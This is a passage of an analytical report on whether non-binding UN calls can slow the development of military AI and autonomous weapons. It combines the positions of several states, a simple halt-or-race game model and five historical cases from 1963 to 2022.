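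Stanley was answering calls to slow AI development that came partly from the industry's own leaders. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had written that developers must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had also backed calls to slow down. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause. Stanley's remark is a good reply to a proposal that the United States stop alone, which is close to what Christof Heyns had asked every state to do in 2013, but it doesn't address a joint pause. To reject a joint pause, an American official has to argue that China would cheat, or that keeping the American lead matters more than the safety a pause would bring.

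The United States still takes part in some discussions. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the American delegation sought a consensus text at the November review conference while Russia obstructed. American delegates also said there that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. Oleg Postnikov, the Russian foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in Interfax's *Олег Постников* (2026) that Washington rejects any limits but still seems interested in the Group of Governmental Experts. A rival's account needs some caution, but the voting record supports this one. Other states can outvote the United States in the Assembly but not in the expert group.

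### Russian and Chinese objections to Western rules

Russia argues that existing law is enough. Its ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that he saw no convincing grounds for preventive restrictions or bans on military AI, according to Mosregtoday's *Небензя*. He added that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and becomes a threat only in the wrong hands. Postnikov cited Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each state does this check itself and does not have to show anyone the result.

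Russian officials also see military benefits. Before voting against the military AI resolution in November 2025, Russia's delegate told the First Committee that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation. The delegate called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). Postnikov mentioned speed and the analysis of large amounts of data.

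States also disagree over who should write the rules. Since 2023 a series of international summits has promoted the "responsible" military use of AI, with the Netherlands and South Korea as early hosts. Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, complained to the Security Council on 23 September that Western states hold these meetings behind closed doors without most developing countries (RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026)). Postnikov thinks the purpose of "responsible use" is to preserve the lead of a few Western states. He also said that the countries demanding an immediate ban have mostly done little serious work on such weapons themselves. He meant this as a criticism, but it is roughly what one would expect, since a government gives up less by banning a weapon it was never going to build.

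Part of Russia's argument has become harder to defend. Postnikov said that states must agree on terms before they can discuss new rules, yet in the same interview he praised the experts' text of September 2026 for including the first working definition of these weapons. Repkin listed ways to keep human control over a system, such as restricting its types of target, limiting where and how long it operates, and being able to switch it off. The ICRC wants states to write similar limits into a treaty. Russia accepts them as long as each government decides for itself which to apply, so no other government could hold Russia to them.

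Chinese officials share the complaint about Western dominance but are more careful about weapons. At the September meeting, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, attacked "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to seek "digital hegemony", as translated in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He asked all countries to be cautious and responsible with military AI, avoid strategic misjudgment and an arms race, and ensure that humans always make the final decision (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026)).

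China's votes are milder too. According to the UN's published record, it was not among the ten states that opposed or abstained on the 2025 resolution on military AI. Antena 3 reports that in November 2026 it was also among the states that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one. None of this requires China to stop anything. Fu's conditions concern how armed forces use AI, and the PLA could meet them, at least as its own government would interpret them, while developing everything in its plans. A state that is behind may also gain from rules that slow the leader, although Chinese diplomats do not make this argument in public.

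Iran stated the fear of exclusion most openly. In November 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that all states have an inalienable right to develop new technologies and that a few countries must not monopolise them. The United States fears that international rules would end its lead, while Russia and Iran fear that rules would make that lead permanent. The same treaty could not do both, but either fear is enough to keep a government from supporting one.

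### Israel and Ukraine

Israel has explained its position less than the larger powers have. It abstained when the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and has since begun voting against. Before the Committee's vote on military AI in November 2025, the Israeli delegate spoke only to explain a vote on disarmament and development. In the CCW, though, Israeli delegates have argued for years that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and that more precise systems can spare civilians.

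Israel also has a defensive reason to develop military AI. Rockets from just across the border can arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to plan each interception. Few governments object to automatic defence against rockets. The dispute is about attack, where Israel's practice makes its humanitarian argument hard to accept on trust. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with very heavy casualties. These figures do not show what the same campaigns would have done without AI. But software that proposes targets faster can let a force strike more of them, so greater precision per strike does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

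Ukraine is the only country discussed here that is developing these weapons quickly while asking for rules. Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because it now included AI, and he called for global rules on AI in weapons. He also said that international law had not protected his country and that "weapons decide who survives". At the review conference in 2026, Ukraine was among the states open to a new protocol.

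The two positions are consistent if the rules would also apply to Russia. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, The Straits Times reports, and autonomy lets Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers, do more with each operator. Operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, and manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while people still decide whether to strike. Jamming may make that human control hard to sustain, because a drone that has lost contact with its pilot can only abandon the attack or finish it alone.

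Several other countries are in between. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the arms-producing states that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. It also reports that European governments support a protocol or are open to one. The most likely explanation is that these governments would join a treaty if the main military powers did, but do not want to be bound without them.

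### A model of two states that halt or race

A simple game theory model can illustrate how the hope of a lead and the fear of a rival work together. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate anything about real countries. Two states each decide whether to halt work on a new military capability or race for it, without seeing the other's choice. The capability proves feasible with probability p. A state gains 60 if it gets the capability first and loses 100 if its rival does. A programme costs 20 whether it succeeds or not. If both states race, they have equal chances of being first, and if both halt, each gets 0.

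A state that races alone can therefore expect 60p − 20. One that halts while its rival races can expect −100p. If both states race, each has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 100 when the capability is feasible. That is an average loss of 20, so each can expect −20p − 20.

If its rival races, a state does better by racing when −20p − 20 is greater than −100p, which is true when p exceeds one quarter. If its rival halts, the state does better by racing when 60p − 20 is greater than 0, which is true when p exceeds one third. A state therefore has a reason to race at lower odds when it fears being second than when it hopes to be first.

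| Probability p | Races alone | Halts alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8 | −20 | −24 | Both halt |
| 0.3 | −2 | −30 | −26 | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 0.5 | 10 | −50 | −30 | Both race |

When p is below 0.25, success is so unlikely that a state would rather save its money, even if its rival is trying to develop the capability. No treaty is needed to stop it. Governments leave many imaginable weapons undeveloped for this reason.

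Between one quarter and one third, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis also used, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare if he thinks the others will. Here, each state halts if it expects its rival to halt, and otherwise races. A joint halt and a race are both stable outcomes, but both states prefer the joint halt.

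A state that thinks its rival will race with probability q does better by racing if q exceeds 1/p − 3. When p is 0.26, the state must be about 85% sure that its rival will race before racing is the better choice. When p is 0.3, a probability of one in three is enough. As the capability becomes more plausible, a state needs more trust in its rival to keep to a halt.

When p is above one third, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. At p = 0.5, both states race and each expects to lose 30, although each would get 0 from a joint halt. Trust no longer helps, because even a state certain that its rival would halt would expect to gain 10 by racing. Stanley's objection to unilateral disarmament is correct in this range, and so is Sanders's view that a joint pause would be better for both countries.

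The two thresholds depend on the value of being first (G), the loss from being second (L) and the cost of the programme (c). A state races against a racing rival when p exceeds 2c/(G + L), and against a halting one when p exceeds c/G. Halving the cost of the programme to 10 halves both thresholds, to an eighth and a sixth. General-purpose models that companies have already paid to train have probably had this kind of effect, since an armed force can now try out an idea for much less than it would cost to build the software from scratch.

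The game is a stag hunt only because L is larger than G, meaning that each state fears being second more than it wants to be first. If the values are swapped, so that the gain from being first is 100 and the loss from being second is 60, a state races against a halting rival once p reaches 0.2, but against a racing rival only once p reaches 0.25. Between those values, learning that the rival had halted would give a state a reason to start racing. Zelensky's case for weapons concerns the loss from falling behind, while Trump's talk of winning concerns the gain from being first. A Chinese planner who takes Trump literally would have little reason to expect Chinese restraint to bring American restraint.

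### What the model leaves out

A country at war does not face the choice in the model. If Ukraine and Russia both stopped work on autonomous drones tomorrow, they would keep fighting with other weapons and the side with more soldiers would benefit, so the value of a joint halt would not be 0 for both. Even in peacetime, the two sides will rarely have the same costs and gains, or agree about p.

A halt is harder to reach when more states are involved, because each state has to guess the intentions of all the others. Even if the United States and China trusted each other enough to halt, they might still worry about Russia, which could gain from being the only one to continue.

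The model also has only one round, with a single winner. Real governments face the same rivals year after year, so one can halt for a while, watch, and resume if its rival does not halt too. That makes cooperation easier than in the model, provided that each can see what the other is doing, which is often difficult with software. Being first may also be worth less than 60. Ukrainian and Russian engineers copy each other's drones within months, and a lead that short may not be worth its cost. An advantage in cyber operations or missile defence could last longer, or matter most in the first week of a war.

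These payoffs leave out accidents. A weapon that mistakes a civilian aircraft for a missile can harm the state that fielded it and might start a war that neither side wanted. This danger concerned Scharre most, and it grows if racing states test less. Including accidents would lower the value of racing for every state, but it might not stop the race, because each government may trust its own engineers too much.

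Groups within a state also have their own interests in military AI: companies want contracts, and officers want commands. Deutschlandfunk's *Genf* (2026) describes the United States, Russia and Israel, which rejected binding rules in November, as countries with large arms industries. Hegseth argued that lasting change must be anchored in military command structures. Once it is, some people's careers will depend on the programme, whether or not a rival still has one. The model counts the money spent on the programme as a cost of 20 to the state, but it is income to these groups.

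Finally, the model does not include the source of each state's expectation about its rival. In the stag hunt, those expectations alone determine whether the two states halt or race. Governments form these expectations from budgets, parades, intelligence reports and speeches, including speeches at the UN.

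## How a call without legal force can change what states do

The two-state model did not explain where a government gets its expectations about a rival. A UN call is one possible source, but a serious argument that it cannot slow an arms race rests on three premises: nobody punishes a state that ignores the call, nobody can tell whether a state that accepts it has really stopped, and any state that stops will fall behind the others. If all three are true, a government would be foolish to listen. But the results of five earlier calls, made between 1963 and 2022, suggest that each premise is true of only some activities.

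### Penalties from outside the UN

Lawyers call non-binding resolutions and pledges "soft law", a loose term for commitments weaker than a full treaty. Such commitments may create no duty, use vague words or leave nobody in charge of interpreting them. Governments often prefer soft law because they can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty and change course as they learn more about a new technology. A government can also abandon it without breaking any law.

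Abandoning a non-binding call can still damage a state's reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. They argue that leaders follow norms to gain legitimacy, to fit in with other states and to be well thought of. A good reputation abroad also helps a government at home, because citizens judge it partly by what other countries say about it. Norms should have the most influence on governments that are insecure about their standing. They probably have little influence on the Trump administration, which openly rejects "global governance". Concern for status can also lead states to acquire weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that some developing states acquire advanced arms more for prestige than for fighting.

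Parliaments, suppliers and allies can put more tangible pressure on states. The European Parliament called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Since 2021, EU law has barred the European Defence Fund from paying to develop autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. This rule is binding and, unlike the UN General Assembly's texts, it covers development. A member state can still pay for such a weapon from its own budget.

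Pressure from suppliers is less reliable. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, and Google did not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Allies also sometimes have little influence. New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s, but the United States kept the weapons and suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand.

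Legislators, employees and allies can act without a UN call, but a call helps them make their case. A member of parliament who wants to cut a programme's funding can cite a standard that most governments have endorsed instead of inventing one.

### Choosing an activity that rivals can see

Some activities are very hard to hide. Seismometers detect underground nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that many countries can track by radar. But nobody outside a laboratory can see engineers improving targeting software.

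The drafters of a call can ask states to halt an activity that rivals can observe. When the United States promised in April 2022 to stop destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests, the State Department described the commitment as "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The drawback is that the visible activity may not be the one that matters most, since a state can stop testing a weapon and still keep it.

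### What a call changes in the two-state model

In the model, the payoff is 60 for being first with a capability, −100 for being second and −20 for running a programme. Suppose the probability p that the capability is feasible is 0.3, which makes the game a stag hunt, and each government thinks its rival is as likely to race as to halt. Racing then has a slightly higher expected payoff than halting (−14 compared with −15), so both race.

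Now suppose the UN calls for a halt, both governments publicly accept, and each lowers to 20% its estimate of the chance that the other will race. Racing now has an expected payoff of −6.8 and halting −6, so both halt. The call worked only by changing what each government expects of the other, since it carried no penalty and brought no inspectors.

If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, governments will still race when each one's estimate of the chance that its rival will race falls from 50% to 20%. At 50%, a government's expected payoff is −10 from racing and −25 from halting. At 20%, it is 2 from racing and −10 from halting. Even if a government were certain that its rival would halt, its payoff would be 10 higher from racing than from halting.

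A penalty for racing can change this. At p = 0.5, a penalty of more than 10 makes halting the better reply to a rival that halts, although racing is still the better reply to one that races. The game is then a stag hunt, and a call can help again. With a penalty above 20, which is more than the programme itself costs, a state does better by halting whatever its rival does. The UN usually cannot impose such penalties itself.

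Even in a stag hunt, a promise may not be believable. At p = 0.3, a state that means to race gets −2 if its rival halts and −26 if its rival races. It would therefore gain by voting for the halt to persuade its rival to stop, then racing in secret. Governments should lower their estimates more when a rival does something that requires a sacrifice or is visible, such as cancelling a test series or passing a law, than when it votes for a resolution.

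### From a call to a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. Campaigners and sympathetic governments first persuade others to accept it. If enough states accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly in a "cascade", as states imitate each other and come under pressure to conform. In the last stage, nobody discusses it any more. One of their main examples is women's suffrage. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

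A norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it, according to Finnemore and Sikkink. They call this finding tentative and note that many norms never reach that point. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. In mid-1997, for example, France and Britain, both producers of landmines, came out in favour of a ban. The United States refused, but the norm spread anyway.

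The October 2026 vote for negotiations does not show that military AI has passed this threshold, although the 163 states in favor are more than four fifths of the UN's members. The states in the suffrage count had let women vote, whereas a government that votes for talks on autonomous weapons has not yet given up anything. The critical states, above all the United States, Russia and China, are also missing from the 163. Their absence matters more than the American absence from the mine ban. Clearing minefields protects a country's own farmers whatever the United States does, but a country that gives up autonomous weapons may have to fight an opponent that has kept them.

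Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest detecting a norm before it changes behaviour by checking whether governments feel they must justify themselves. American officials, for instance, explained at length why they still needed mines in Korea. By this test, human control over weapons is probably becoming a norm. China's ambassador says that humans must always make the final decision, and Russia's deputy ambassador has listed ways to keep control. There is no sign of such a norm against development. Hegseth defended his planned command by citing cost and the lessons of Ukraine, and did not address whether building these weapons was wrong.

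The difference fits what Finnemore and Sikkink report, which is that clear, specific norms spread better than vague ones, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent people when the chain from cause to victim is short. "A machine must not decide to kill a person" has both advantages, while "States should slow the development of military AI" has neither. But some scholars doubt that a norm's content explains much. Richard Price, whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite, argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states never banned.

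### How a call can do harm

A call can weaken the states that obey it. In the model at p = 0.5, a state that halts while its rival races has an expected loss of 50, compared with 30 if both race. The rival's expected result improves from a loss of 30 to a gain of 10. In practice, the pressure to obey is greatest in countries with a free press, independent courts and companies whose staff can protest. If European firms refused to work on autonomous drones because of a UN appeal, Ukraine would lose suppliers, while Russia's arms industry would continue as before.

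Governments can also use soft law to put off a treaty. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes binding and non-binding rules as possible "antagonists", as well as alternatives and complements. A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can offer voluntary principles instead and then argue that the treaty is unnecessary. The American proposal in October 2026 to spend five years on a non-binding instrument would have allowed this, whatever its purpose. The two-year mandate that the CCW's parties adopted in November carries a similar risk. It includes no call to pause development during the talks, so engineers could finish the weapons the text is supposed to cover while diplomats are still reporting progress on it.

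### Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963

On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly asked all states not to place nuclear weapons, or other weapons of mass destruction, in orbit around the Earth. Its records show that it adopted the request, resolution 1884, without a vote. The only two countries that could soon have put such weapons in orbit, the Soviet Union and the United States, had already said they did not intend to, and the resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), began by welcoming their statements.

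The two countries gave up little by promising not to put bombs in orbit. A bomb in low orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and its owner has to keep control of it for years. Each country already had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. This may be why they accepted the restriction even though neither could inspect the other's satellites.

Four years later, states made the request law, in almost the same words, in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. All nuclear-armed states have joined the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon into full orbit, but in the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that would have carried its warhead along part of an orbit, and argued that this was allowed. China tested a similar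 system in 2021.

The restraint may not last much longer. According to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*, German media reported in late November 2026 that NATO intelligence services expect Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite this year. NATO has not confirmed this, and in 2024 Russia denied developing such a weapon. Russia has also stopped registering its military satellites with the UN, after decades of doing so under a separate treaty. In *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell explains that trackers can still see the objects and infer that they are military, but they cannot see what is inside.

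The 1963 call probably did not cause the two powers' restraint, since it came after their statements. But it extended their bilateral understanding to every other state and supplied wording for a treaty.

### Drift-net fishing, 1991

Large drift nets are walls of fine nylon mesh, often tens of kilometres long, that hang in the open sea and catch dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with squid and tuna. The Assembly first recommended limits on them in 1989 and did so again in 1990, both times by consensus, but some fleets expanded anyway.

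The third request, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), was far more precise. In this resolution, numbered 46/215, the UN General Assembly called for fleets to halve their fishing effort by 30 June 1992 and to stop altogether on the high seas by 31 December. The Assembly acknowledged that this would harm fishing communities and invited governments and campaign groups to report violations to the Secretary-General. Japan, which had one of the largest fleets, had circulated a rival draft in October 1991. By 20 December it had given way, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to a United Nations list.

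The American government had lobbied hard for the moratorium, as Salem Press' *Great Events from History* notes, and it could penalise countries that refused to comply. A 1971 law, the Pelly Amendment, already allowed the president to ban fish imports from countries that undermined conservation programmes. In November 1992, weeks before the deadline, a new law closed American ports to vessels that used large drift nets on the high seas and required import bans against countries that would not stop them.

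Most large-scale drift-net fishing ended. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *LARGE-SCALE PELAGIC DRIFT-NET FISHING AND ITS IMPACT ON THE LIVING MARINE RESOURCES* reports a December 1994 draft in which governments acknowledged "substantial progress" since 1992, though problems remained. Taiwan, which had a large fleet but no seat in the UN, also stopped, and this is good evidence that trade pressure mattered.

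However, a drift-net ban is a much easier case than an arms race. Aircraft can spot the nets, and a fleet that stops loses income but does not leave its country open to attack. The United States also wanted the ban for its own reasons. American fishermen were losing salmon to the nets, and the Bering Sea Fishermen's Association was among the groups that campaigned against them.

### India's and Pakistan's nuclear programmes, 1998

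India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172 (United Nations, 1998, meeting record). It demanded that the two countries refrain from further tests. It also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles that could carry them, and to stop producing material for bombs. Of the five calls, this one comes closest to asking for a halt to development.

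The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and it used "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda, so on a strict reading of the Charter the resolution was a request. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, pointed out that it contained no sanctions and said the sanctions some countries had already imposed were unjustified. Pakistan's delegate told the Council that India's tests had left his country with no choice but to "exercise its nuclear option", which is the response the model predicts when a rival has already raced.

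India and Pakistan have not announced another nuclear test since, but they went on building weapons and missiles. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) lists both among today's nine nuclear-armed states. Testing was probably easier to give up because foreign seismometers would detect another explosion, and both governments had less need for further tests after showing that their bombs worked. Stopping the programmes would have left each country without its deterrent against the other, and nobody could have checked that the other had stopped too.

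The resolution was only part of the reason testing ended. India had already announced, before the Council voted, that it would stop testing. Sanctions and lost aid probably mattered more. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the foreign ministers of the G8, a group of large industrial countries and Russia, warned on 12 June that the tests had damaged India's and Pakistan's prospects for development. But the United States lifted most of its sanctions in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and in 2008 it agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology.

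### Human cloning, 2005

Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby, and France and Germany proposed a treaty against it in 2001. But governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create an embryo to obtain stem cells for research or treatment. The United States and others wanted to ban both kinds. Unable to agree on a treaty, the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration in March 2005 (resolution 59/280). It called on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

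Each government could decide for itself how much the wording covered. According to the United Nations record, South Africa's delegate said it was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, so fewer than half of the members voted for the text.

The states that mattered most for the research said at once that they would ignore the UN declaration against human cloning. Britain called it a weak, non-binding political statement, and China, India, Japan and South Korea said their policies or laws would not change. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reported that the Bush administration nevertheless treated the result as a victory. Even the United States, which voted in favour, never passed a federal law against human cloning, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon became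 the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos.

This call may have done harm. Singapore's delegate complained that efforts to write a treaty on reproductive cloning had been "hijacked", and Britain blamed governments that would not accept therapeutic cloning in other countries. Those governments demanded a ban on both kinds of cloning, which helped prevent a binding ban on reproductive cloning, the kind nearly everyone opposed. The UN still has no treaty on either. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same choice between a narrower ban and no treaty if the broadest prohibitions cannot win consensus in Geneva.

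### Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022

Countries carried out 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds between 1968 and early 2022, creating more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to the Arms Control Association. In November 2021, Russia blew up one of its own satellites with a direct-ascent anti-satellite missile, which flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft straight to its target (Common Dreams, *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space*, 2026). Five months later, the United States promised to conduct no more destructive tests of these missiles and asked other countries to do the same.

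The United States gave up little by promising to stop destructive anti-satellite tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the country depends more than others on satellites that debris could destroy, and that it had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a purpose-built anti-satellite weapon. It could also keep developing one, since the promise allowed tests against simulated targets.

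In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted an American draft as resolution 77/41, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). It called on all states to commit not to conduct such tests and presented that commitment as a first step that might contribute to binding agreements. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* gives the vote as 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Only four countries had shown that they could destroy a satellite with such a missile. Of these, China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained.

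By October 2023, 37 states had committed not to conduct destructive antisatellite missile tests, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct ascent antisatellite missile tests*. Most of them had never been able to conduct one. Companies had a clearer interest in the commitment, because debris threatens their satellites. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had signed a statement supporting it, according to the foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

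Russia's November 2021 test is the last publicly known one that destroyed a satellite. It is hard to say how much the call contributed to this pause, since such tests were already rare and China had not destroyed a satellite since 2007. China and Russia also have a reason to hold back without any pledge, because the debris would endanger their own satellites.

The competition has moved to weapons that the resolution does not cover. RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) says that 13 countries are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites, and that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. In September 2026 the United States confirmed that it has weapons in orbit. A month later a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a ground-launched missile, according to Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, citing Reuters. It is unclear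 whether the projectile hit the missile, and CBS News reports that the test left no debris field. Both governments have complied with the resolution, though China never accepted it.

### Comparing the calls and placing military AI

The table compares the five calls and adds three possible requests about military AI. Its entries are judgments, and others might reasonably disagree with some of them.

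| Activity to stop | Cost of stopping | Visibility of cheating | Penalties | Leading powers' interests | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | Low | Poor | None | Both superpowers in favour | Treaty in 1967, no known breach |
| Drift-net fishing, 1991 | High for some fleets | Good | American import bans | United States in favour, Japan at first against | Mostly stopped |
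| Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes, 1998 | Very high | Good for tests, poor for development | Sanctions, soon lifted | Permanent Council members in favour, India and Pakistan against | Tests stopped, programmes continued |
| Human cloning, 2005 | High for some researchers | Poor | None | Divided | Research continued |
| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Low | Very good | None, but debris harms the tester too | United States in favour, China and Russia against | No known tests, other space weapons continued |
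| Developing autonomous weapons | High, very high in wartime | Very poor | Limits on some EU funding | United States, Russia and Israel against binding rules | |
| Using machines to select and attack people | High where jamming cuts off pilots | Poor | Public criticism | United States and Russia against binding rules, China in favour of human control | |
| Letting software order a nuclear strike | Low | Poor | None | China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have endorsed human control | |

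Five selected cases cannot prove a general rule. The table has nearly as many possible explanations as calls, and the explanations overlap, since a powerful state that wants a halt is also the most likely to impose penalties. Two of the five calls had nothing to do with weapons. A different selection might look worse for the UN, because people remember the calls that led to treaties and forget many of the rest.

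A call without penalties or inspection preceded a lasting restraint in 1963, so the sceptical argument is too strong. The size of the vote is also a poor guide to whether states will comply. The Council was unanimous in 1998 and the programmes continued, while the drift-net fleets obeyed a third call after some had ignored two others that the Assembly had also adopted by consensus. It seems to matter more whether the states that have to stop would lose much by stopping and, if they would, whether someone is able and willing to penalise them for continuing.

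On this evidence, a call to halt the development of autonomous weapons has poor prospects. It most resembles the demand that India and Pakistan end their nuclear programmes, because states would give up a lot by stopping and could easily hide cheating. It is harder in that the most powerful states would also have to stop, and nobody is in a position to punish them. The solution that worked for drift nets needs a government with a large market and a strong interest in the halt. The United States and China have the markets but are developing the weapons. The European Union also has a large market, but several of its members build such weapons, and it depends on the United States for much of its defence.

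A prohibition on machines that select people as targets has somewhat better prospects, mainly because it is a clearer norm and governments already feel a need to say that humans make these decisions. Following the anti-satellite example, states could first give up some visible part of the activity, but there is no obvious candidate, since an autonomous drone in flight looks much like a remotely piloted one.

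Human control over nuclear launch is the issue most like the one the General Assembly's successful call addressed in 1963, in resolution 1884. Few leaders want to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so they give up little by promising to keep it, even if nobody can check. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made that promise in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a demand that six nuclear-armed states voted against, rather than building on these statements. A resolution modelled on 1884 would welcome the existing statements and ask the other nuclear-armed states to match them. It would leave out much that non-nuclear states want, including any limit on software that sorts warnings and shapes what a leader believes in the few minutes available.

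## What changes once a military AI capability is shown to work

Governments give up little by forgoing a weapon they doubt would work. In the two-state model, both states halt development without a treaty as long as the probability p that a capability is feasible is below a quarter. A single successful test can end this restraint by removing the doubt.

### What counts as a verified capability result

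A verified capability result is evidence that a system can do a task, checked well enough that rival governments believe it. A company selling a drone meant to find and destroy tanks without a pilot might advertise a 90% hit rate, which is a claim. It might also invite generals to a range to watch the drone destroy a tank parked in the open on a clear day. That is a staged demonstration, because although the drone did destroy the tank, the company chose the target, the weather and which flights the generals saw.

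To verify the result, testers who do not work for the company would choose the ground, hide some tanks under nets, park tractors among them and count every miss. Before it could use the weapon, the army would still need a production line, spare parts, trained crews and software that engineers can update when the enemy changes its camouflage.

Rivals also have to believe the result. A secret test may convince the army that ran it, but a rival that never hears of it has no reason to change its plans. A rival can also believe a false claim. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful of these missiles, but the United States was already planning to build hundreds.

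Governments rarely invite rivals to their weapons tests, so a rival that wants to know whether a capability works has to repeat the experiment, detect physical traces of it, take apart captured equipment or rely on a tester it trusts. Relying on a tester works badly when the evidence would help competitors. In autumn 2026 four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information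 "that could accelerate other AI developers". The report was still informative to readers who trust METR, but a Chinese ministry that does not trust it would have had little evidence to check.

### From whether to when

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a convincing result before either state in the model has a weapon. Both now know that the capability is feasible, so p becomes 1. If its rival halts, a state expects a payoff of 40 from racing and 0 from halting. Against a racing rival, it expects −40 from racing and −100 from halting. Both states therefore race and each expects −40, which is worse than a race at any lower value of p.

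If p was 0.3 before the publication, the two states might have had a stable joint halt, because each expected the other to keep it. Now each state would gain by breaking the halt even if it were certain that its rival would keep it. A penalty for racing would have to exceed 40 to make the joint halt stable again, four times the penalty needed at p = 0.5, and exceed 60 to make halting the better choice whatever the rival does.

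A successful demonstration also changes the arguments inside a government. Before it, a finance minister can refuse a general's request by saying the weapon may never work. Afterwards, the general can reply that somebody will build it, and they argue instead about how soon to start, how much to spend and whether to let a rival be first.

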